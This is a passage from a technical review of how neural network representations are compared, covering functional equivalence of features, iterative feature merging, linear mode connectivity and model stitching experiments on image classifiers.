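and the same substitution works for each later layer. A's activations equal B's, up to an invertible map, at every layer and for every input in D. The converse also holds, because if Aₗ(x) = τₗ(Bₗ(x)) at every layer, both routes lead to Aₗ₊₁(x). With a fixed input, the definition is therefore the same thing as exact value-level agreement at all layers at once. It is stricter than agreement at one layer, and it does not offer an alternative to comparing values.

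We could avoid this conclusion by allowing other maps at the input, but the resulting equivalence would be hard to accept as sameness. Suppose we rearrange the first-layer weights of a copy of B so that its output for an upside-down photograph is B's output for the upright one. The two networks would be functionally equivalent, with τ₀ turning the photograph upside down, even if they gave different outputs for every photograph in the collection. Similarly, if τ_L can be any invertible map, it can swap the outputs for "cat" and "dog". The definition implies the same outputs only if τ₀ and τ_L are both the identity.

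The kind of map allowed in between also matters. In the 2023 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues required only that the maps be invertible, although they described them as linear in the discussion. On a finite set of inputs, the broader definition excludes almost nothing. If neither network ever gives two inputs the same activations, we can define τₗ to send Bₗ(x) to Aₗ(x) for each x, and the equation holds even when one of the networks is untrained. The version published at ICLR in 2024 requires linear maps. This solves the problem unless a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. In that case, linear maps can also match almost anything, as Kornblith and colleagues showed for canonical correlation.

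Chen and colleagues object that features at a distance of exactly zero hardly exist. The same objection applies to their own equation, which requires exact equality, and they concede that simple maps between different networks are unlikely to satisfy it. An approximate version would need a tolerance, and therefore a distance between the equation's two sides. Exchangeability at a single layer is a weaker condition that would not force the activations to agree, because downstream layers may discard some of the differences.

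### Equivalent units within one network

Chen and colleagues also compare a network with itself to count the different features in each layer. Here, a feature is a single unit, and the maps reorder units. Leaving every unit in place always satisfies the definition. According to their "feature duality" theorem, another family of maps also satisfies it if and only if two units in the same layer have equal activations. They define a layer's feature complexity as the size of its largest set of units in which no two are equivalent.

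The theorem holds only if the map at the input is the identity. In the network for |x₁ − x₂|, swapping the two inputs swaps the two hidden units and leaves the output unchanged, so these swaps satisfy every comparison. Yet the units have different activations whenever x₁ ≠ x₂. If the inputs are not reordered, the theorem follows by the same induction as before. Any permitted reordering must then leave the layer's activations unchanged, so each unit has the same value as the unit it replaces.

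Within a network, then, functional equivalence again means equal values, without the usual allowance for scale. A unit whose activation is always twice another's counts as a separate feature. If one of three units always equals the sum of the other two, feature complexity is still three. Counting linearly independent units would give two, which seems closer to the paper's informal description of complexity as the dimension of the layer's most compact representation.

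Units with equal activations can also affect the network differently. Suppose two units' activations, h₁ and h₂, always equal the same value h, and the next layer computes 3h₁ − h₂, which is 2h. Setting the first unit to zero changes the result to −h, while setting the second to zero changes it to 3h. The units are equivalent under the theorem, but they have different causal roles.

### Does a flat line between two networks imply equivalence?

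Although they regard their condition as strong, Chen and colleagues claim that a well-known phenomenon satisfies it. List all the weights and biases of network A as θ_A and those of B as θ_B, and consider the networks with weights

αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B  for α from 0 to 1.

These lie on the straight line between A and B. The loss is the average penalty for wrong answers on a data set. If it is nearly constant along the line, A and B have linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a solution that training has reached.

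Two networks can compute the same function and still fail this test. Halfway between the network for |x₁ − x₂| and its reordered copy, each incoming weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is zero, so the output is zero for every input. In *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe two ways to obtain connected networks. One is to train a single network briefly, copy it, and continue training the copies separately. The other is to train two networks independently and reorder the units of one to match the other, minimizing the distance between either their weights or their activations. For independently trained ResNets, a family of image classifiers, the researchers followed earlier work and made the networks 32 times wider than usual to remove the rise in loss between them.

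Chen and colleagues claim that if network A and a reordered network B have linear mode connectivity, then A and B have functionally equivalent features, with the reorderings as the maps. But functional equivalence has to hold for every input, and linear mode connectivity only constrains the average loss, which can be the same for networks that give different outputs. For example, two classifiers that each mislabel 500 of 10,000 photographs have the same error rate even if they never mislabel the same photograph.

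The proof covers the gap by starting from a stronger property, layerwise linear feature connectivity. For every input and every layer, this requires the activations of the network at point α on the line to equal the same mixture of the two networks' activations:

αAₗ(x) + (1 − α)Bₗ(x)

Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the property, proved that it implies linear mode connectivity. If both networks have an error rate of at most ε, no network on the line between them has an error rate above 2ε. They support the converse only with experiments, in which linearly connected networks approximately satisfied the property in nearly all layers, up to a scaling factor.

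No proof can close this gap, because there is a counterexample, though an artificial one. Add a third hidden unit to two copies of the network for |x₁ − x₂|, with an outgoing weight of zero in both. In A, let the unit compute max(0, x₁ + x₂), and in B let all its incoming weights be zero. Every network on the line between them computes |x₁ − x₂| exactly, so the loss is constant along it. But on the input (1, 1), A's hidden activations are (0, 0, 2) and B's are (0, 0, 0), and no invertible linear map can take one to the other, because linear maps send zero to zero.

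Even if we grant the stronger property, the last step of the proof fails. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the property leads to

(W_A − W_B)(Aₗ₋₁(x) − Bₗ₋₁(x)) = 0

From this, Chen and colleagues infer that W_A and W_B give the same result when applied to B's activations, but this doesn't follow. Suppose each network has one unit with activation 1, W_A is 2 and W_B is 3. The product is zero because the activations are equal, but W_A gives 2 and W_B gives 3 when applied to B's activation.

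If the inference were valid, the induction above would show that connected networks have identical activations at every layer once we reorder their units. Zhou and colleagues measured the angles between the activations of connected networks specifically to rule out this trivial case, and found that the activations were not aligned. Two of the three researchers who proposed the definition also worked on that study.

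Linear mode connectivity does seem to indicate a looser agreement in values. Zhou and colleagues found that the ReLU behaves almost linearly between connected networks, so applying it to a mixture of the two networks' totals gives nearly the same result as mixing their activations. For a single unit, this holds exactly unless one total is positive and the other negative. Matched units must therefore be active on mostly the same inputs, although their activations may differ in strength.

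Transitivity gives another reason not to treat connectivity as a test of sameness. If A has the same features as B, and B the same as C, then A should have the same features as C. Chen and colleagues' definition meets this requirement because applying one invertible map after another gives an invertible map. For linear connectivity, Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024) argue in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that existing evidence supports only the weak claim that each pair of networks has some reordering that connects it. The strong claim is that one reordering of a network connects it to all the others at once. They found early signs that this may be possible, as the rise in loss among three networks shrank when they made the networks wider.

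Later work has explained more about the connections than about the features. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in linear networks (those without ReLU) with invertible weight matrices, suitable reorderings connect all the solutions with zero loss, though not necessarily along straight lines. The definition is also easy to apply to these networks. If W₂W₁ is the same matrix in two of them, an invertible map always relates their hidden layers, so all the solutions have functionally equivalent features. Braun (2025) notes that their internal representations can still differ in ways that affect representational similarity analysis. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes networks from 2024 in which researchers fixed some of each unit's weights so that the units could no longer be swapped. These networks could be linearly connected without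 reordering, which fits the idea that unit order is a major obstacle to linear connection.

### Iterative Feature Merging

To estimate feature complexity in practice, Chen and colleagues use an algorithm called Iterative Feature Merging. It looks for pairs of units with similar weights, so it needs no data. In a convolutional network, a "unit" here is a whole channel, a single filter applied at every position in the image. For units m and n in layer l, the distance is

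D = ‖incoming weights of m − incoming weights of n‖² + ‖outgoing weights of m − outgoing weights of n‖²

The algorithm merges the two units with the smallest distance between them into one, summing their incoming weights and averaging their outgoing weights. With a ReLU, merging two units that have the same incoming weights and biases doesn't change the network's output. For example, if both have an activation of 3 and their outgoing weights to some unit are 1 and 2, together they contribute 3 + 6 = 9. The merged unit has an activation of 6 and an outgoing weight of 1.5, which also gives 9. If either unit came from an earlier merge, the algorithm weights the average by the number of original units in each.

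Merging continues until the smallest distance in the layer exceeds β times the largest. Chen and colleagues tried ten values of β between 0.01 and 0.2. To compare architectures, they chose the largest β that kept test accuracy above 95% of its original value. The number of features counted as different therefore depends on how much accuracy we are willing to lose. Choosing β this way also requires labelled data, although the merging does not.

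On CIFAR-10, the method reduced VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional classifier, to 23.03% of its parameters, and accuracy fell from 93.51% to 91.78%. It removed a smaller share of the units, because the number of weights between two layers is the product of their widths. If every layer shrank by the same proportion, about 48% of the units would remain. ResNet18 could lose up to 60% of its parameters without a significant drop in accuracy.

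On ImageNet, merging could remove a much smaller share of the parameters, only about 5% for the VGG networks and about 10% for ResNet50. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the harder task, which would require more distinct features. If so, the extensive redundancy on CIFAR-10 may reflect the use of an oversized network on an easy task more than a general property of trained networks. They tested only image classifiers, and in the ResNets they merged units only in the last two blocks.

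They draw two further conclusions about complexity. Of two ResNet50s trained with different settings, the more accurate one (80.86% against 76.13%) lost accuracy faster as units were merged, which they interpret as a sign of more diverse features. One pair of networks is weak evidence for this, because the training settings could have affected the weights in other ways. They also found that complexity in the VGG networks rises over the early layers and falls towards the end. The rise is hard to interpret because VGG's early layers have far fewer units, but the fall occurs where the layers are widest.

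Some groups of merged units responded to recognizable parts of objects or animals. Chen and colleagues used guided backpropagation, which highlights the parts of an image that activate a unit, and found groups in VGG16 that responded to the cabin, the wheels or the container of a truck, and one that responded to the legs of horses, cats and dogs. These are selected examples from the middle of the network.

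### Duplicate units or inactive ones?

Two units can be close in D because they have learned the same thing or because neither has learned much. D does not adjust for the size of the weights, so any two units with tiny weights are close, even if their weights are unrelated. Chen and colleagues report a smallest distance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ among the 512 units of VGG16's last convolutional layer, and either explanation could account for it. They trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights unless the task loss keeps them large.

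The merging rule may make this worse. Suppose three units have the same incoming weights w and the same outgoing weights. After two of them merge, the new unit has incoming weights 2w, and its distance from the third is ‖w‖² instead of zero. The published algorithm does not correct for this, so an exact duplicate with large weights can remain unmerged while units with small weights continue to merge.

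Chen and colleagues also tested equivalence directly by swapping the units that their distance had matched and moving along the line between the original weights and the swapped ones. Accuracy hardly changed, whereas swapping the same number of random units reduced it sharply. But exchanging one pair of units moves the weights by a squared distance of exactly 2D, so when D is close to zero the whole line is very short. Accuracy is then almost guaranteed to stay flat along it, whether the units are duplicates or inactive.

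In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) separated these cases in a similar network, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with a smooth relative of the ReLU. They divided the squared distance between two units by the average of their squared weight sizes. For two tiny but unrelated units, the result is about 2, while the undivided distance would be nearly zero. They separately counted units with weights below 10% of the layer's maximum as vanishing.

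They still found large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. They explain that ordinary training updates cannot separate two units whose weights are exactly equal, or revive a unit whose weights are all zero. The randomness of training on small batches can pull units towards either state, and higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. Real duplicates and vanishing units therefore both occur in networks like the one Chen, Zhou and Yan studied, and without a similar count for that network, we cannot tell how much of their reduction came from each. Chen, Zhou and Yan's definition treats two units that are always zero as equivalent. Merging such units saves parameters but is not evidence that the network learned a feature twice.

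D can also match different units or miss equivalent ones. It ignores biases and normalization layers, so two units with the same weights may be active on different inputs. If we rescale one of two duplicate units, the distance between them is no longer zero, although the network still computes the same function.

### Merging before and after 2023

*Unified Data-Free Compression* (2023) lists two pruning methods that need no data, training or fine-tuning and predate the one Chen and colleagues believed was the first. One of them, *Neuron Merging* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020), removed 64% of VGG-16's parameters on CIFAR-10 and kept an accuracy of 93.16%. Chen and colleagues removed more but lost more accuracy, and because the starting networks differed, we can't tell from these figures which method is better. *RED* (Yvinec, Cord and colleagues, 2021) also merged redundant units according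 to the distance between them, without using data.

Newer methods still merge similar units but do not require them to be exactly equivalent. Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, group units by k-means clustering and correct for how merging changes the spread of activations. They tested this "model folding" on ResNet18 and on LLaMA-7B, a language model, and report results comparable to compression methods that use data. Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Less, Fold More*, compare folding with deleting units. They prove that folding changes the weights less if it can keep one more dimension than deletion, and that under mild smoothness assumptions it also changes the network's function less. This result compares how much each method changes the network, so it does not depend on any two units being the same.

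How well similar weights can substitute for similar activations seems to depend on how much we compress the network. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) tests merging in networks whose units use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, instead of a ReLU. On the small images of digits and clothing in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a method that used only the weights worked well at moderate compression, but a method that also used data when merging was more accurate at high compression. We would expect this if the first mergers combine near-duplicates and later ones combine units with different weights that behave alike on the inputs the network receives.

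## If one network can run on another's features, did they learn the same thing?

Chen, Zhou and Yan's definition requires two networks to agree at every layer, and almost no real pair can satisfy it. Stitching is a less demanding test of whether features are exchangeable. It joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small trained map. Many researchers took a successful stitch as evidence that the two networks had learned the same features, but later experiments have made that hard to believe.

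### How to stitch two networks

We start with two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, freeze their weights, and choose one layer in each. For an input x, let s(x) and r(x) be the activations at the sender's and receiver's chosen layers. Let R be the receiver's layers after the chosen one, so the receiver's normal output is R(r(x)). We then insert a map T between s(x) and R, so the joined network outputs R(T(s(x))). We train only T, then compare the joined network's accuracy on new photographs with the receiver's own.

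T is usually affine, so each of its outputs is a weighted sum of the sender's activations plus a constant. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid of positions with one number per channel at each position, and T applies the same weights at every position. In a transformer, T applies the same weights to each patch of the image. If the two grids differ in size, we resize one first.

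There are two common ways to train T. Task loss matching looks for the map that makes the joined network best at the task:

min over T of the average of ℓ(R(T(s(x))), y)

where y is the correct label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Direct matching looks for the map that best reproduces the receiver's own activations:

min over T of the average of ‖T(s(x)) − r(x)‖

Direct matching doesn't use the labels or the receiver's downstream layers, and we can compute a least-squares solution in a single step. The distance that remains after the affine transformation measures how closely the features' values agree, and the accuracy of the joined network measures how exchangeable the features are.

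A stitch can succeed even when the sender's layer holds less information than the receiver's, as the two-unit network for |x₁ − x₂| shows. Suppose the receiver is this network cut after its hidden layer, so that R adds h₁ and h₂. The sender is a copy cut after its output, so it passes on only u = |x₁ − x₂|. The map T(u) = (u, 0) makes the joined network correct on every input, and so do (½u, ½u) and (2u, −u). But on the inputs (1, 4) and (4, 1), the receiver's hidden activations are (0, 3) and (3, 0), while the sender gives 3 both times, which doesn't show which input was larger.

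If the two orders are equally common, direct matching produces (½u, ½u). These activations also give the right output, but for u = 3 they are about 2.1 away from the receiver's own. They also make both hidden units active at once, which never happens when the receiver runs normally.

### The early case for stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They called the joined networks "Franken-CNNs" and counted two representations as equivalent if the hybrid performed as well as the originals. The hybrid often came close, and for early layers it could do so even when the original networks had learned different tasks, such as recognizing scenes and recognizing objects.

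Two groups took up the method independently in 2021. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) contrasted two extreme scenarios. In "snowflakes", networks trained in different ways learn incompatible representations, even if they all perform well. In "Anna Karenina", named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

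Their results favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. The stitching penalty, defined as the joined network's error minus the receiver's, was at most three percentage points between networks that differed only in their random start. It was at most five between ImageNet classifiers trained with labels and networks of the same architecture trained by self-supervision, although CKA scores in the self-supervised comparisons ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. When the sender had wider layers or was trained for longer or on more data, the joined network could be more accurate than the receiver. Between networks with different random starts, stitching worked at every layer, so one could replace a network's layers one by one with another's and still have a working network at each step.

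Bansal and colleagues also argued that stitching is better in principle than a score such as CKA. Adding 1,000 columns of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitching map can give those columns a weight of zero. Stitching also has a direction, so it can show that A's layer can replace B's but not the reverse. And a three-point drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9. However, the stitching result depends on the task used to measure accuracy.

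One danger of stitching is that the map learns the task itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. When they also retrained the receiver's downstream layers, they could no longer distinguish a trained sender from a random one by the result. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also suggests stitching from a randomly initialized network to measure how much unwanted learning the map does.

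In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) compared the two ways of training the map. For each of three convolutional architectures, they stitched together networks that differed only in their random initialization. With task loss matching, stitched ResNet-20 networks were nearly as accurate as the receiver at most layers, and the worst result, after the first convolutional layer, was still 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching worked well at some layers, but accuracy collapsed at others.

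This gap has two possible explanations. Direct matching treats all deviations from the receiver's activations alike, so it may reproduce large variations that barely affect the downstream layers and miss small ones that affect them strongly. In that case, task loss matching is better at finding the features the receiver uses. Alternatively, task loss matching may find activations that produce the right answers without resembling the receiver's features. Csiszárik and colleagues noticed that CKA could differ among stitches that performed equally well, which fits either explanation.

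### Stitching distant layers

These studies mostly joined layers at the same depth, but Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. They trained 16 small ResNets, with ten to eighteen layers each, to above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. They reasoned that if each layer had its own function, a sender's layer should fit at most one or two of the receiver's layers.

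A sender layer's features worked in every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier. The joined networks reached nearly 90% accuracy, even when the two layers were far apart. Accuracy was lower when an early sender layer fed a late receiver layer. Untrained networks gave low accuracy in most positions, so the map between the layers could not have produced the high accuracy by itself. The same pattern appeared between the larger ResNet18 and ResNet34.

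Hernandez and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first is that a late layer may keep more detail about the image than people assume, or it may keep little beyond the class, in which case the map needs to pass on only the class. The second, which they called hacking, is that the map produces unrealistic activations that happen to trigger the right answer.

To test the second explanation, the researchers trained other maps to reproduce the receiver's activations and used them as a baseline. If the task-trained maps were hacking the receiver, their output should have been many orders of magnitude further from its normal activations than the baseline's. It was usually further, but not by as much or as consistently as they had predicted, so they drew no conclusion. The maps trained to reproduce activations could not reach high accuracy even after thirty passes through the training data,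 whereas the task-trained maps needed four.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They then used several methods to find which layer of a network was most similar to a given layer. Within one network, the answer should be the layer itself. Between two networks, they expected the layer at the same depth, as Kornblith and colleagues had. The table shows how often each method gave the expected answer.

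| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
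| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

Guessing would give 12.5% for the ResNet, which has eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformer, which has twelve. Between transformers, task loss matching was therefore barely better than guessing, and no method did well.

The results within a network are more surprising because a perfect solution is available. If we stitch a layer to itself, the identity map leaves the network unchanged. Balogh and Jelasity started training each map from the direct-matching solution, which here is the identity, but training for accuracy moved the map away from it.

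They then tested whether the maps produced activations unlike the receiver's own. For each layer, they trained a detector to separate the receiver's activations on CIFAR-10 photographs from its activations on unrelated images, and applied it to the stitching map's output. Their score is 0.5 if the detector cannot tell stitched activations from ordinary ones and 1 if it separates them perfectly. After task loss matching, the score was often close to 1, even though the joined networks were mostly very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the activations looked ordinary to the detector.

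Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching, scored by the joined network's accuracy. They checked this score on three image datasets with Ding, Denain and Steinhardt's tests. When they deleted directions from a layer, the score's rank correlation with a linear probe's accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. When they varied the layer and the random start, direct matching and CKA did about equally well. These tests show that the score tracks how much class information a linear probe can read from a layer. They were not designed to detect whether two networks use different evidence to reach the same classes.

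### Stitching colours, noise and birdsong

The two bird networks, one relying on shape and the other on plumage, are an example of this. Smith, Mannering and Marcu built a simpler version in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025) and showed that stitching can join networks that represent very different information.

They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST's handwritten digits and trained ResNet-18 classifiers on several variants. In one, the background colour was random, so the network had to recognize the digit. In another, the digit was random, so the network had to recognize the colour. A third variant had coloured backgrounds without any digits. They then trained and tested the stitching maps on images in which digit and colour always agreed, so the right answer could be found from either one.

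Every sender tested could be stitched into the digit network at every layer, and the stitched network was always more accurate than the digit network alone. A sender trained only on blank coloured squares raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9% when stitched in before the first block. But the images given to the stitched network still contained digits, and a network trained on colour may pass on some information about shape without using it.

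To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They stitched the colour-only sender to a receiver that had been trained on greyscale digits and classified 99.0% of them correctly. They trained and tested the map only on blank coloured squares. The joined network classified 100% of the squares correctly at every stitching point, although the images contained nothing the receiver had learned to recognize.

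Next, they replaced the sender with ten random points in activation space, one for each class, and surrounded each with a cloud of 6,000 noisy copies. The map could route these clouds into the digit network with full accuracy. It could also route 1,000 clouds into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, at least from the third block onwards. The table gives the accuracies for this experiment and three others on larger networks. "Stylized" stands for a network trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so that the network had to rely more on shape.

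| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.77% | 96.59% | 100% | 100% | 76.13% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) into birdsong | 15.40% | 25.00% | 75.60% | 88.40% | 77.98% |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.39% | 61.53% | 70.43% | 74.34% | 60.18% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.61% | 17.60% | 45.45% | 49.17% | 76.13% |

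The birdsong network classified spectrograms (pictures of sound recordings) into ten species. Smith and colleagues matched each species to one kind of ImageNet object and fed the network activations from an ImageNet classifier. The joined network beat the baseline only at the last stitching point. The Stylized sender never reached the ImageNet network's accuracy, so stitching does not succeed with every pair.

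They also found that using stitching to identify the better representation gives contradictory results. Stitching the colour-only sender into the digit network improved the digit network's accuracy, which should mean that the colour features are better. But stitching in the opposite direction raised the colour-only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, which implies the opposite. Even stitching the digit network into itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. The map can evidently adapt a network to the images used for stitching, as well as translate between representations.

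### Why separate clusters are enough

Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters, one for each class, with centres μ₁ to μ₁₀. For each class c, choose a point t_c in the receiver's activation space that the downstream layers assign to that class. Unless the centres happen to lie in a special position, such as three on a line, there is a single affine map with

T(μ_c) = t_c  for all ten classes.

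This requires only nine dimensions, and most layers have many more. Any activation close to μ_c is mapped close to t_c, so if the clusters are tight enough, the receiver labels nearly all activations correctly. This holds whether the clusters come from digits, colours or random numbers. A convolutional network's map has less freedom because it must use the same weights at every position. This may partly explain why stitching noise into the first two blocks of the ImageNet network failed. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have helped.

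We can also pair the centres with the target points in any order. Smith and colleagues tested this by stitching networks to themselves with the labels shifted by one, so that the correct label for an image of a 7 was "8". The joined networks could learn the shifted labels with little or no loss of accuracy, especially at later layers. A faithful translation of the sender's features would have failed, because the receiver would have labelled a 7 as "7".

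If this explanation is right, stitching should fail as the clusters begin to overlap. When Smith and colleagues increased the noise radius from 0.5 to 1.0, the accuracy of a digit network with noise as its sender fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The drop is in the predicted direction but small, and they did not keep increasing the radius until stitching failed.

Clusters also offer a simple explanation for the results with distant layers. A late layer of a good classifier has largely separated the classes, so a map can send each class to a suitable point in a much earlier layer of the receiver. An early layer has not separated the classes yet, and if we stitch it to a late layer of the receiver, too few layers remain to separate them.

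### Do the failures count against the original method?

In the experiments with blank squares, noise and birdsong, the map learned a task that the receiver had never been trained on. Bansal and colleagues had used stitching to compare networks on the same task, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately departed from this. Comparing the joined network's accuracy with the receiver's is therefore less meaningful, because the digit network's 99.0% is for recognizing handwriting and the joined network's 100% is for recognizing colours, which is easier.

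A defender of stitching could also point to the control with untrained senders. When Smith and colleagues fed blank squares through an untrained network and stitched it into the digit network, accuracy was again 100% at every layer. Anyone who ran this control would have known that a high score in this case was not evidence that the two networks had learned the same thing. Untrained senders also improved on the digit network in the earlier experiment, where digit and colour agreed.

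Smith and colleagues reply that Bansal and colleagues never made the control a condition for using the method. They add that untrained layers can preserve clusters, and they used a linear probe to confirm that colours remain perfectly separable in an untrained ResNet-18. Both points are correct, but they are good reasons to require the control. The control would not settle every case, since an untrained sender may fail on difficult photographs while two trained senders succeed using different evidence.

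The result for ImageNet and Stylized is closer to normal use than the coloured squares, because both networks had learned the same classes and the map was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. From the third block onwards, the joined network was more accurate than the receiver alone, even though ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture and the Stylized network on shape. This result is less conclusive than the one for the coloured squares, however, because the sender's activations probably contained some information about shape as well.

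The layer-identification test assumes that layers at the same depth should match, but exchangeability doesn't require a layer to fit only its counterpart. A late layer that has already separated the classes can replace an earlier one without reducing accuracy. The test also picks only the layer with the highest score, so when several stitches are nearly as accurate as the original network, a handful of test photographs can cause an error. The 63.75% and 24.17% therefore show that accuracy after task loss matching hardly distinguishes a network's layers, which is a serious weakness in a measure of similarity.

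The detector results do not depend on that assumption. They show that a receiver can work well on activations it would never produce from a photograph. This is a serious objection to inferring that the sender learned the receiver's features. It does not matter to an engineer who wants to build a new model from parts of old ones and only needs to know whether one layer can replace another.

A failed stitch is also ambiguous evidence. Balogh and Jelasity think task loss matching can still show that two networks are not functionally similar, since such a permissive method should succeed if any can. But Smith and colleagues point out that training may have missed a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the result depends on where training starts, and they got the most stable results by starting from the direct-matching solution. A failure from that starting point, with adequate training,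 is better evidence of incompatibility than a failure from a random start.

### Inputs that the sender cannot distinguish

Stitching does not measure each network's invariances, which are the changes to an input that leave the network's activations at the chosen layer the same. The shape-based bird network might give identical activations for a grey heron and a heron painted pink, whereas the plumage-based network would not. Ordinary stitching never includes the pink heron among its inputs, so it cannot detect this difference.

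Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, use such inputs to train the map. They adopt a technique from Nanda and colleagues (2022) for finding "identically represented inputs", pairs of inputs for which a network has the same activations at a given layer. For each training photograph x, they start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels in 200 steps, until the sender's activations for the new image x′ are nearly the same as for x:

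‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ / ‖s(x)‖ ≤ ρ

where ρ is a small tolerance. The sender's layer then gives almost the same activations for x′ as for x, but the two images look nothing alike.

They then train the map on the new images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary photographs. If the receiver also responds to x′ as it does to x, the target is the same as in ordinary stitching, and so is the map. Otherwise the map learns the wrong translation. In the bird example, the sender has the same activations for the pink heron as for a grey one, but the plumage network might classify the pink bird as a flamingo. The map would then learn to turn the heron's outline into "flamingo", and the joined network would classify an ordinary photograph of a heron differently from the receiver.

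This works only if the map's training target comes from the receiver. If we train the map on the true labels, as in the usual form of task loss matching, replacing x by x′ changes almost nothing, because the sender's activations and the label stay the same. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore used true labels only to check that their images were good substitutes. For the main comparison, they matched the receiver's output probabilities, its activations at the stitched layer (direct matching), or its activations at that layer and several later ones. They called the third method functional latent alignment.

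As a score, they used agreement with the receiver's predictions instead of accuracy. If p and q are the lists of class probabilities from the receiver and the joined network, the agreement on one photograph is

p·q / max(p·p, q·q)

which is 1 if the lists are identical and, unlike a comparison of accuracies, falls if the networks make different mistakes.

In the first experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same ResNet-18, a CIFAR-10 classifier. The first sender was the receiver itself, the second was a copy trained from a different random start, and the third was a self-supervised network. The fourth was trained on photographs with added coloured pixels that revealed the class, so it could classify them without using the object. Without those pixels, its accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

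Ordinary stitching gave high agreement for all four senders in the deep layers, including the one that relied on the coloured pixels. After training on the substitute images, agreement for that sender fell quickly to chance as the stitching point moved deeper. For the other senders, agreement fell more steeply the more their training differed from the receiver's. The team had hoped to see this pattern, and it occurred with all three kinds of target.

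The second experiment tested whether the map could use clues that neither network had learned. The team stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 classifier, using photographs with coloured pixels that neither network had been trained on, and measured how much agreement dropped when they swapped the pixels between classes. With ordinary stitching, all the methods relied on the pixels, including direct matching, so Balogh and Jelasity's remedy does not prevent this kind of learning. Training on the substitute images greatly reduced the reliance on the pixels, often to almost nothing.

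A third experiment led Athanasiadis and colleagues to revise Balogh and Jelasity's 2023 finding that ordinary image classifiers are functionally similar to robust ones, which are trained to withstand small malicious changes to a photograph. The new method showed clear differences between the two kinds. They also found that two robust networks resembled each other more than any other pairing did. This agrees with earlier evidence that ordinary networks develop idiosyncratic invariances and that robust training reduces them.

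The test is directional, because the substitute images depend only on the sender's invariances. If the sender represents both shape and plumage and the receiver uses only shape, the receiver cannot distinguish any two birds that the sender cannot, so the two networks can pass the test. Stitching in the opposite direction would reveal the difference. Layers can also share the same invariances without being exchangeable. If one layer scrambles another in a complicated way without losing information, both distinguish exactly the same inputs, but there may be no affine map between them.

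The method may also be too strict for some purposes. The substitute images start as noise, and neither network would normally encounter anything like them. Two networks could rely on the same parts of every real photograph but still respond differently to these images. A low score therefore shows that the networks differ on some possible inputs, but not that they use different evidence on ordinary photographs. Substitutes restricted to realistic images, such as herons in different colours, would better test whether they do, though they would be harder to generate.

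The main findings held on other architectures and larger photographs, with some exceptions. On a small vision transformer, matching the output probabilities still let the map exploit the coloured pixels to some extent. On a larger one, the same method failed a basic check because it could not recover the identity map when the sender and receiver were the same network. Athanasiadis and colleagues found no single best target and describe a trade-off between finding alignments at all and avoiding new clues. They tested only image classifiers and note that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for judging the results.

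## Can networks share a function without sharing features, or the reverse?

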